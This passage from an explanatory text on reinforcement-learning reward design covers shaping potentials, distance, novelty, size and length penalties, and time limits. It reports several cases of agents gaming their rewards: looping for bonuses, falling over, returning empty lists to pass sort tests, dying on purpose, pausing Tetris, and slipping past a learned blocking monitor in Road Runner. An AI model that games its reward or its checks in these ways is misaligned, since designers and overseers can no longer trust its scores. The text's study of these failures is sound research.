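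For episodes that end, the shaping sum contains the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017) showed that the guarantee therefore also requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state, including failures.

Let the potential be 10 minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that it is 0 at the start and 10 at the goal. Suppose a ditch lies on the direct route, one metre short of the goal, and falling in ends the episode. A safe detour takes 30 steps, and reaching the goal is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the ditch keeps its potential of 9, an agent that rides into it after nine steps collects 0.99⁹ × 9 = 8.2 points of shaping. The detour earns 0.99³⁰ × 10 = 7.4 points of shaping and 0.7 for the goal, a total of 8.1, so the agent earns more by riding into the ditch. If both endings have a potential of zero, the shaping on each route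 adds up to zero and the detour earns 0.7 more.

### The same optimum, but different learning

The theorem describes the best policy, which an agent in training has not yet found. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential to set the agent's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. The choice of potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly change how long the agent takes to find it, because the agent has to unlearn any errors in its initial estimates.

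In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this difference in two navigation tasks. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The barrier in between was a wall in one task and a strip of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The layout changed every episode, and each episode lasted at most 324 steps. The policy had no memory and saw only part of the grid, either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

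Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the learning algorithm and its settings fixed and varied only the reward and the size of the agent's view. They compared the plain arrival reward with three main additions. The first was a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The second replaced that distance with the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. The third was a naive bonus that rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance without penalizing increases, as in the bicycle experiment. They made 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination they tested, and preregistered their main comparisons. The table shows the success rate averaged over training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

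| Task and view | Arrival reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task. Their final policies looped in nearly every episode, and an episode that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of bonus, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. This is a better test of the bicycle explanation than the original anecdote, because most runs with the straight-line potential did learn, and that reward used the same distances and differed only in that it penalized the agent for moving away from the goal.

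In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line potential with both views. It also beat the arrival reward alone, though with the larger view the result was borderline (p = 0.0499). Agents trained on the arrival reward alone soon stopped dying in the lava, and then failed mainly because they could not find the opening. In a sample of their runs, 88 percent of the episodes that timed out ended with the agent still on the near side. The shortest path leads through the opening, so this potential gave agents the information they lacked. With a wall instead of lava and the larger view, agents nearly always learned from the arrival reward alone, so shaping could add little.

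With a wall and the smaller view, shaping appears to have lowered performance. The straight-line potential reduced the average score by 0.12, a statistically clear difference. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although every run with the plain arrival reward learned it. The average for the shortest-path potential is lower still, but with so few runs and such uneven results, the difference could be due to chance.

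Shaping also increased the number of early deaths. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava under the plain reward, 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the rule about terminal states. Their potentials were negative everywhere except in the lava and at the goal, where they had to be zero, so stepping into either raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava immediately earned about 0.5 points of straight-line shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. An agent that continued to the goal would eventually collect the same total, but an untrained agent would not yet have learned this.

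The cause of the three failed runs is less clear. With a negative potential, an agent gets a small reward for every step on which it does nothing, like the tenth of a point in the bicycle example. Discounting makes this harmless over a whole episode, but the algorithm learns from shorter stretches and from rescaled rewards. In the failed runs, the agent collected 2.51 to 2.77 points before discounting when an episode timed out, and 2.11 to 2.14 when it reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding a constant to the potential, so that the agent lost a little reward for waiting instead. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation.

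Results from two small grids and one configuration of one algorithm show that a reward with a correct optimum can still slow learning or prevent it within the available training time. They are too limited to show how often shaping backfires.

### Straight lines and shortest paths

Rewarding an agent for reducing its straight-line distance to a goal steers it wrong wherever the route first leads away from the goal. If a wall stands in between, the agent scores best by pressing against the wall, and every route around it lowers the score at first. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite drone experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which no flights succeeded at 9 metres per second when the reward used straight-line distance, while 43.75 percent succeeded when it used shortest-path distance. Those rewards were not potential-based, so some of the difference may come from how they were structured.

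One response is to mark the dead ends and reward the agent for staying away from them. Hlynsson and Wiskott point out that this can create new dead ends, and they argue for measuring distance as the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal. In a room with a key and a locked door, for example, an agent without the key may stand next to the door but still be many actions from opening it.

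Counting actions is easy with a complete map, but a designer who has one could often compute the route directly. Without a map, the agent has to learn the distances. In *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Steccanella and Jonsson (2022) learn them from recordings of past behaviour. If a recording shows the agent going from one state to another in 12 steps, the shortest route can take at most 12. They train a network to place states in an abstract space where the distance between two states is as close as possible to the recorded number of steps, with a penalty for exceeding it. The potential is the negative of the distance to the goal in this space.

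The recordings must cover the relevant states, which brings back part of the original difficulty. In one of Steccanella and Jonsson's tasks, an agent must get a car out of a valley, but random driving leaves it stuck at the bottom. For this task and similar ones, they used recordings of other agents that were already learning to solve it. A potential can be no more informative than the knowledge used to build it, and that knowledge is often scarce in tasks with sparse rewards.

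### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko get this knowledge from a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input. They give the model two images from the robot arm's own experience and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They then train a second network on these answers to score each image, and use the score as the potential. The scores stay below 0.9, while the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Without this limit, the drop to a potential of zero at the end of an episode could cancel the reward for success.

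The small models were not accurate at comparing images. They chose correctly in 60 to 75 percent of cases on three kitchen tasks and in 48 to 59 percent on four simpler tabletop tasks, where always picking the first image would have scored 49.5 percent. The model for the tabletop tasks picked the second image at least 80 percent of the time.

Müller and Kudenko compared two ways of using such judgements, with five training runs each. Adding the learned score directly to the arrival reward helped in some tasks but interfered with learning in three: pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and flipping a light switch. When they used the score as a potential, agents learned faster in every task than with the arrival reward alone. Agents also learned the button task faster than with a dense reward written by people. The improvement was slight on the two tasks where the model's judgements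 were no better than chance.

They also replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. When all its answers were wrong, the agents started more slowly than those given only the arrival reward, but they still learned to open the door and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make the agent explore more. They conclude that bad judgements only slow learning, because the optimum cannot change. That is correct in theory, but in the grid experiments the slowdown sometimes lasted the entire training run. Different baselines probably explain much of the contrast between the two sets of results. The robot arms seldom reached the goal without guidance, so almost any guidance helped, whereas most agents in the wall task did well without it.

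### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

When distance to the goal misleads, a more radical response is to ignore it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), where they evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one set of runs, the fitness function measured how close the robot ended up to the goal. In another, it measured novelty without reference to the goal, using how far the robot's final position was from those of other robots, past and present.

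In a hard maze with dead ends near the goal, selecting robots for closeness to the goal produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting for novelty did so in 39 of 40. Random selection succeeded in 4 of 40, so rewarding closeness did no better than selecting at random. In an easier maze, selecting for closeness worked but took about three times as many trials as selecting for novelty.

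In the hard maze, a robot at the goal had the highest possible distance score, and no robot could earn more by going in loops, so the score was not misspecified in the way the bicycle's reward was. But a robot in a dead end near the goal outscored one that had found the beginning of the right route, so evolution kept discarding the robots needed to reach the goal. Dharna and colleagues call such low-scoring but useful results "stepping stones". Selection for novelty kept these robots because they had ended up somewhere new.

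Searching for novelty suited this task unusually well. Walls enclosed the maze, and two coordinates described a robot's final position, so a population that kept reaching new places would eventually reach the goal. In a larger world, there may be endless new behaviors that never lead to the goal.

Agents can also exploit a reward for novelty, as Whidden's Pokémon agent did by staying near the animated water and flowers. His program kept an index of reduced-size screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed from all of them by more than a threshold. At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room. Once outdoors, it could earn reward much more easily by watching the animation than by travelling to the next town. The maze robots could not raise their score by standing still because it depended on where they ended up.

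Dharna and colleagues connect the case to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks the unexpected gets stuck in front of something that keeps changing. They attribute this case to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that registered only whether flowers were present would not have got stuck in this way. But Dharna and colleagues warn that it might find another source of endless variety among the things it could still perceive, and that in more complicated tasks the designer may find it harder to identify that source.

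## What happens when size counts in the score?

Size often affects a score without anyone intending it, unlike distance, which designers include on purpose. A tall body has stored energy before it moves, and a long answer can include more of the details that a judge likes. When designers do add a term for size, they usually want less of it, because material, memory and computing time cost money. Training then keeps extra size only if it improves the rest of the score on the training tasks enough to offset the penalty.

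### Tall bodies that fall over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, building the creatures from jointed blocks. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that he hoped for limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving forward.

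Height raises this score because a taller body travels farther when it falls. When a uniform pole topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's length. For a 10-metre pole that is 5 metres, or an average of 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds. Every small increase in height raises the score immediately, whereas a leg helps little until the controller can swing it in rhythm.

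Sims kept the velocity measure but first let each creature collapse with its muscles switched off. Scoring started only when its centre of mass had stopped sinking, so it could no longer use its initial height to gain speed. His later creatures shuffled, hopped or crawled like inchworms. The change may have put long-legged creatures at a disadvantage, because they now started from a collapsed position and might have to stand up before they could walk.

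Peter Krčah later used a different simulator to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored them by the maximum height of their centre of gravity. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. He then switched to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, a measure on which a motionless tower scores nothing.

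The new runs produced some extremely tall creatures that scored as if they jumped nearly ten times as high. Krčah watched them and saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. A longer pole lifted the foot higher, so the revised score still rewarded height. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have removed most of the gain, because the head was near the ground when the foot was up.

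### Agents that redesign their legs

Sims and Krčah never meant to reward size. Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, put it into the reward deliberately. His simulated walker carried a head on two legs across random terrain. Each leg had an upper and a lower part, and the agent could change the length and width of every part by up to 75 percent. It learned these dimensions together with its policy, and the body stayed fixed during each episode. To save material, Ha multiplied the rewards in some runs by

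1 + log(original leg area ÷ new leg area).

The factor is 1 for legs of the original area and, if the logarithm is natural, about 2.4 for legs with a quarter of that area. The table gives leg areas from one representative run and average scores, excluding the bonus, over ten runs.

| Terrain | Body | Leg area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Original | 100% | 345 |
| Easy | Learned | 33% | 354 |
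| Easy | Learned, with bonus for small legs | 8% | 330 |
| Hard | Original | 100% | 300 |
| Hard | Learned | 95% | 326 |
| Hard | Learned, with bonus for small legs | 27% | 312 |

On easy terrain, the agent cut its leg area by two thirds even without the bonus, mostly by making its legs thinner. With the bonus, it shrank them almost to the smallest size Ha allowed and lost 24 points as a result. On hard terrain, which has obstacles and pits, the agent could not complete the course on legs that small. It made them as thin as before but kept them long enough to get across, and it lost 14 points because of the bonus.

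Ha multiplied the reward by a factor that grew as the legs shrank, so an agent could not profit from tiny legs while standing still, as it could have if he had added a bonus for smallness. But multiplication doesn't ensure that the agent still walks well. In the representative run on easy terrain, the body learned without the bonus scored 359, which the factor for its leg area would have raised to about 757. For legs at 8 percent of their original area, the factor is about 3.5, so a walking score of only 215 would have been enough to match it, well short of the 300 above which Ha's benchmark counts the task as solved. The small-legged walker in fact averaged 323, but it was much less reliable than the original body, with scores that varied by ±68 points between trials instead of ±0.9.

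The limits on leg size did as much as the reward to keep the designs sensible. Ha warns that without such limits, training can produce unrealistic bodies. In one attempt with looser limits, it produced an extremely tall walker that reached the exit by falling over, much as Sims's creatures had done 24 years earlier.

### Programs that grow

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, which tend to grow over many generations without working any better. Practitioners call this bloat. A program can acquire an instruction that adds zero, or a branch that never runs, without losing fitness. Such dead code may even protect a program's offspring, since a random change to it breaks nothing. Long programs are slower to run and harder to read, and they have room to memorise test cases, like the lookup table in SpecBench.

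A common remedy is to give each program the score

error + λ × length,

where a lower score is better and λ is the price of one unit of length. Suppose a program has to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. There are ten tests, and a is the larger number in five of them. Length is the number of variables and operations.

| Program | Length | Errors | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
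| a | 1 | 5 | 5.1 | 7 |
| if a > b then a else b | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |

The longer, correct program uses five more symbols than the wrong one and avoids five errors, so it scores better when λ is below 1, ties at 1, and scores worse above 1. Any λ above zero is enough to remove code that does nothing. For example, a version that returned a + 0 and b + 0 would also make no errors, but its extra symbols would make it score worse than the six-symbol program.

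Of the useful code, a size penalty first removes the parts that handle rare cases. If a is the larger number in nine of the ten tests, a program that always returns a makes only one error, and a λ of just over 0.2 is enough to favour this shorter program, even though it still fails whenever b is larger.

Weak tests add to the advantage that a length penalty gives short, wrong programs. Lehman and colleagues describe the use of GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty code, on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. A length penalty would probably have increased this program's advantage over a real repair, since returning an empty list takes very little code.

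A large λ can also hinder the search. Each part of a complicated program adds to its length penalty before the parts work together, so selection may discard the program while it is incomplete and leave a population of trivial ones. Designers can instead use length only to break ties between programs with the same error. This never sacrifices accuracy on the tests for brevity, but it ranks a huge table of memorised answers above a short general rule that makes one more mistake.

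### Answers that are too long or too short

For language models, length can enter the score through the reward model, a network trained on judgements of answers. People often prefer thorough answers, which tend to be longer, so the reward model may learn to give credit for length itself. The policy can then raise its score by repeating points and adding caveats. A designer can subtract a fixed amount per word, but this cancels the bias only if the amount is right, and it also penalises full explanations where they are needed.

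Reasoning models can write too much even when no judge prefers long text. They write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, extra working costs nothing. It does cost computing time, which grows with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so developers add a length penalty. In a simple form given by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a wrong answer still earns 0 and a correct one earns

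1 − λ × length.

Suppose a model can work for either 1,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the penalty λ is 0.05 per thousand tokens. A correct answer then scores 0.95 after 1,000 tokens and 0.60 after 8,000.

| Question | Correct after short working | Correct after long working | Average reward, short | Average reward, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Hard, long working helps a little | 30% | 40% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
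| Hard, long working helps a lot | 30% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

On the easy question, the penalty saves 7,000 tokens and lowers accuracy by two percentage points, which most designers would accept. On the second question, it lowers accuracy by ten points, eliminating a quarter of the correct answers. With a larger λ, short working would score higher than long working on the third question too.

Penalising the length of wrong answers as well would encourage the model to give up. If it had a 20 percent chance of solving a problem after 8,000 tokens, it would score 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 on average, while an immediate wrong guess would score close to zero. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore applies its length term only to correct answers, although any answer that exceeds the maximum length scores −1.

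### What shorter answers cost

*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that combining a length penalty with a reward for correctness often makes models perform worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem, which is one of two causes it gives. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), however, a model with 7 billion parameters could cut its reasoning by 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and still answer correctly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its answers much less. The paper attributes this difference to the problems being too easy for the larger model, which made most of its working unnecessary. It also warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

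*DLER* (2025) reports that training on a small dataset shortened responses by 55 percent but reduced accuracy on some tasks. Selectively merging model weights recovered the accuracy, but the reduction in length fell to 47 percent, so the merged model's answers were about 18 percent longer than those of the less accurate model. *DLER* attributes the loss of accuracy to insufficient data, so the result isn't clear evidence that the length penalty hurt performance on hard problems in particular.

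Even a length penalty that looks neutral can reduce accuracy. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trained a model that reasons in internal numerical states instead of written words. The penalty compared the correct answers to each question with one another and averaged zero across them, so the total reward for a group of answers rose only when more of them were correct. Training still made the answers shorter and less accurate, probably because it reinforces individual answers, and the shorter correct answers in each group scored higher than the longer ones. To fix this, the paper applied the penalty only when enough answers in the group were correct and otherwise rewarded longer reasoning.

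Other designs also tie the penalty to the model's success. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalises length only as an answer nears the maximum. For correct answers, it multiplies the penalty by a power of the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If the power is 1, the penalty is nine times as large for a question the model solves nine times in ten as for one it solves once in ten. An answer that reaches the maximum without finishing always gets the full penalty, so the model gains nothing by running to the maximum on hard questions.

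The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a method that turns the penalty off when accuracy over a whole batch of questions falls. This is a coarser safeguard. If a tenth of the batch is hard and accuracy on those questions drops from 60 to 30 percent, batch accuracy drops by only three percentage points, which could be mistaken for noise.

*DLER* disputes how much the form of the penalty matters. It blames the poor accuracy in earlier work mainly on weak optimisation methods, and gets its own results with truncation, which simply cuts answers off at a set length. Better optimisation can help a model find short solutions it would otherwise miss, but it cannot fit a solution that needs 6,000 tokens into a limit of 4,000. *DLER* itself shortened its two models' responses by a further 15 and 11 percent by tightening the limit for easy questions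 and loosening it for hard ones.

### What a fixed size term assumes about later tasks

A fixed penalty on size is appropriate only if later tasks reward size about as much as the training tasks did. On Ha's easy terrain, longer legs added less reward than the penalty took away, so the agent shortened its legs nearly as far as it was allowed to. Its score did not reflect how useful longer legs would be at the edge of a pit. Similarly, code for a rare case looks wasteful if the tests omit that case, and long reasoning looks wasteful if a model trains only on easy problems.

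Adding harder tasks to the training set helps, but if most tasks are easy, the points gained on a few hard ones may not outweigh the penalty for extra size. The size of a body or a program is fixed before it is given a task, so the designer has to decide which hard tasks it must handle and check its performance on those separately from the average score.

A language model can vary the length of its responses, so it could in principle be brief on easy questions and thorough on hard ones. During training, the algorithm can identify hard questions by their solve rate, but measuring that rate takes many attempts at each question. In use, the model has to estimate difficulty from the question itself. If a question looks like the easy ones from training but contains an unfamiliar complication, the model is likely to stop too soon.

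## How do time penalties, time limits and episode endings change behaviour?

Designers often subtract a little reward at every step when they want a robot to finish quickly. When staying upright is the hard part, they instead add a little at every step, which is called a survival bonus. The return includes no rewards from after the episode ends, so the learning algorithm in effect values everything after that point at zero. An agent that receives a survival bonus therefore loses reward by ending the episode early, but one that is penalised at each step can improve its return by ending the episode, even by crashing.

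*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that idealised agents seek or avoid death depending on whether their rewards are negative or positive. The choice of reward scale can therefore affect behaviour. Scoring each step from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1 takes away one point per step. In a task of fixed length, both scales favour the same policies, but if the agent can affect the length, the change favours policies that end the episode soon.

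### Crashing to save time

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points at every step. If it crashes, it loses another point and the episode ends. If it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points. A serious attempt takes 50 steps, so the robot loses 5 points whether or not it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, trying earns 10p − 5 points on average, while crashing at once earns about −1. When p is below 0.4, the robot therefore scores higher on average by crashing at once.

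A trained robot that succeeds eight times in ten earns 3 points on average by trying, so this reward works for it. An untrained robot hardly ever succeeds, and it first learns to crash. It then makes few attempts and has little chance to improve. A designer who checked the reward only against competent behaviour would miss this problem.

Raising the crash penalty to 5 points removes the robot's reason to crash at once in this example, because a failed attempt then loses no more points than a crash. But if failed attempts tend to end in crashes, a very large penalty can make standing still score better than trying. A robot that stands still for 50 steps loses 5 points. If the crash penalty is 40 and every failed attempt ends in a crash at the last step, trying scores better on average only when the robot succeeds more than 80 percent of the time. The designer could instead lower the penalty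 per step to 0.02. The robot then never gains by crashing at once, but finishing 30 steps sooner earns it only 0.6 points instead of 3, so it has less reason to hurry.

Agents that play the Atari game Road Runner die on purpose for a related reason. The player controls a bird that scores points by eating birdseed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes agents that learn to time their deaths so that they repeat part of the first level. They score more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The bird loses a life but the game continues, so the agent can collect more points on its next pass through level one. Like the robot, the agent chooses a bad ending because it would do poorly at the real task.

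To prevent deaths on the first level, Saunders and colleagues in some runs penalised each death by far more than the agent could otherwise earn in an episode. The agents still didn't stop dying altogether, and at times they got stuck in policies that led to quick deaths and huge penalties. Experiments with the game Pong suggest that this is partly because an agent that has learned to avoid a penalised state no longer experiences the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned.

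In other runs a person watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves, and a second network then learned to do the blocking. Deaths were rare until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, apparently because the blocking network did not detect the danger in that unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training data and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

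### Waiting instead of finishing

Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 1 point per step, the time limit is 100 steps, and reaching the goal adds 10 points and ends the episode. A robot that waits earns 100 points, while one that reaches the goal at step 20 earns 20 + 10 = 30. The goal reward would have to exceed 80 points to make up for the 80 steps of lost bonus. Alternatively, the designer could drop the bonus, or let the episode continue after success so that the robot keeps earning it at the goal.

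In 2013 Tom Murphy wrote a program that plays Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely. The program had no survival bonus, but the next piece would have ended the game, so pausing was the only way to avoid a loss.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports a milder case in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying alive. Some agents that trained without discounting or information about the time left learned to stay in place and collect at least the bonus. They had little to gain by hopping badly, since a fall would also have ended the bonus.

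In Hopper, though, an agent can learn much of the task from a survival bonus alone. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent with the same positive reward at every step. It scored around 1,000, about a third of an expert's score, and did better than an agent that learned by directly copying an expert's recorded actions. The paper studies imitation learning, where a hidden survival bonus can make a method look as if it has learned from the expert.

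### Hidden step costs in imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning derives the agent's reward from recordings of an expert, so nobody has to write a reward for the task. A network called the discriminator is trained, throughout the agent's learning, to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, which is high for actions that look like the expert's, and the agent's reward increases with D. The designer must still choose the formula that turns D into a reward, and the usual formulas differ in whether they give positive or negative rewards.

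| Reward at each step | Possible values | What it favours besides imitation |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Zero or positive | Long episodes |
| log D | Zero or negative | Short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Short episodes early in training |

The third formula tends to give negative rewards at first because the discriminator can easily tell an untrained agent from an expert. The agent can then avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode, before it has learned much about imitating the expert.

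Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect of the first formula in a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, then to state 2 again and the goal. A discriminator comparing these two policies assigns D = 1/2 to the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the move to the goal and 0 to the move back. Using natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because the agent receives the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice. The detour would earn less only if that reward were below about 2 percent of the reward for reaching the goal.

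*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in experiments. In every environment, agents given positive rewards failed to learn, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well in tasks that ended only when the agent succeeded. In a task called GoToDoor, which could also end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes than a neutral reward but also fewer successes, because agents were ending episodes without completing the task.

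Kostrikov and colleagues repair the bias by giving endings a learned value instead of zero. They treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. They add this state to both the expert's recordings and the agent's, with a flag that marks it, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. If the reward for being in the absorbing state is r_a, the last step of an episode is worth

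r + γ × r_a ÷ (1 − γ),

where r is the ordinary reward for that step and the second term is the value of receiving r_a for ever afterwards. If the expert finishes quickly, its recordings contain the absorbing state more often than those of an agent that loiters, so the discriminator rewards the agent for finishing. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state looks unlike the expert, and an agent that falls gets a low reward from then on. In practice, training was more stable when the learning algorithm worked out this value step by step than when the researchers used the formula directly.

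They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for or push blocks, using demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no repair, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it soon learned to imitate them. The repair may be weaker in tasks with both good and bad endings. The absorbing state looks the same after every ending, so the agent gets the same reward there after a success as after a failure, and only the steps before the ending can distinguish the two.

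The same idea applies to rewards that people write. The robot with a penalty of 0.1 per step gained by crashing because it avoided the penalties for the remaining steps. If a crash at the first step also incurs the 4.9 points of penalty that the other 49 steps would have brought, the robot earns −6 by crashing and at least −5 by trying. The designer should not add this penalty at the goal as well, because every episode would then have the same total time penalty and the robot would have no reason to hurry. With discounting and no time limit, the step penalty and a penalty of this kind at every ending would together form a potential-based reward, which requires a potential of zero at endings.

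### Timeouts are not always endings

Time limits also end episodes, and they can be part of the task or only part of the training. A chess clock is part of the game, so a player should use the remaining time well. A robot that must walk indefinitely has no deadline, but researchers may still stop each training episode after 300 steps so that the robot starts again from a variety of positions. Pardo and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm has to handle these two cases differently.

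Most algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the return they expect from it. They update an estimate after every step by using the estimated value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping. The update moves the estimate towards

r at a true ending, and
r + γ × V(s′) at any other step,

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If the time limit is only a convenience for training, a timeout belongs to the second case. The robot is still upright and could have gone on earning reward, so the algorithm should bootstrap from its last state.

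Treating timeouts as true endings can make an algorithm underestimate the value of a state. Suppose a robot always stays upright and earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Being upright is then worth 100 points in the long run, but the algorithm's update target at the last step of each episode is 1. If episodes last 300 steps and the upright states all look alike to the robot, it appears to face a 1 in 300 chance of a sudden ending at every step, and the estimated value settles at about 75. With episodes of 50 steps, it would settle at about 34. A clumsy robot that falls within a few steps never reaches the limit, so this error grows as the robot improves. Pardo and colleagues think this explains why standard agents on some walking tasks keep pace with better-designed ones at first and then stop improving.

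If the limit is a real deadline, the agent needs to observe how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states. The agent starts in the first, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to the second earns 1 point, but the agent can't leave and loses a point at each step there. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that can't observe the time left can't tell which step is the last, so its best policy is never to jump.

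A small grid shows how much depends on the treatment of the time limit. One corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move costs a point, and staying in place is free. Every episode ends after three steps, or sooner if the agent reaches one of these corners. The same learning algorithm produced three different policies:

| Treatment of the time limit | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
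| Timeout as a true ending, no clock | Heads for the nearest prize, even if it is too far away |
| Timeout as a true ending, with a clock | Heads for the nearest prize if there is time, otherwise stays in place |
| Bootstrapping at the timeout | Always heads for the larger prize |

The second policy is right for a three-step game and the third for a game without a limit. The first is right for neither.

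In a driving task, the agent had to reach an exit nine places ahead in a slow queue. At each step, it had a 50 percent chance of advancing if it stayed in the queue and an 80 percent chance if it overtook, but overtaking also carried a 10 percent risk of a fatal collision. Agents that could see the time left learned to weigh it against the remaining distance when deciding whether to overtake. Without that information, agents learned a fixed mix of the two actions for each position, which depended on how their training happened to start.

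Pardo and colleagues also compared agents with and without a clock on 19 standard control tasks, using the algorithm PPO and ten random starting points for each task. The clock improved results on several tasks, and it helped more without discounting, when the agents without a clock often failed badly. With a 300-step limit, Hopper agents with a clock learned to leap forward just before time ran out, which added a little distance. They would have fallen if the simulation had continued, so a robot that has to keep going would learn the wrong behaviour if it were trained with a clock.

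For such robots, bootstrapping at timeouts worked much better than treating them as endings. One Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps later hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. It trained on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and in 1,000-step tests it reached far more targets than the standard agent. Bootstrapping also solved a problem that other researchers had attributed to experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them again. In a grid task, large stores had slowed learning considerably, but their size made almost no difference once the algorithm stopped treating timeouts as endings.

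An agent can often do reasonably well without either remedy. Pardo and colleagues note that timeouts may be rare, and that an observation such as distance travelled may reveal the time. Bootstrapping needs a reasonable estimate of the last state's value, which is hard to get if training never explores what comes after that state, so they recommend starting episodes from varied positions.

### The discount factor as a soft time limit

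A small discount factor can also hide mistakes about time limits, because it gives little weight to distant rewards. Discounting by γ at each step gives the same average return as leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, and a discounted reward loses half its value for every 69 steps of delay. With γ = 0.999, the average episode lasts 1,000 steps.

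The discount factor can therefore change which behaviour is best, even if the rewards stay the same. For the robot that can either crash at once or try to reach the goal, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty for a full attempt from 5 points to 3.95 and the value of the goal from 10 to 6.11. The goal loses more value because its reward comes at the end, while the penalties start immediately. The robot now needs a success rate of about 48 percent, instead of 40 percent, for trying to be better than crashing at once.

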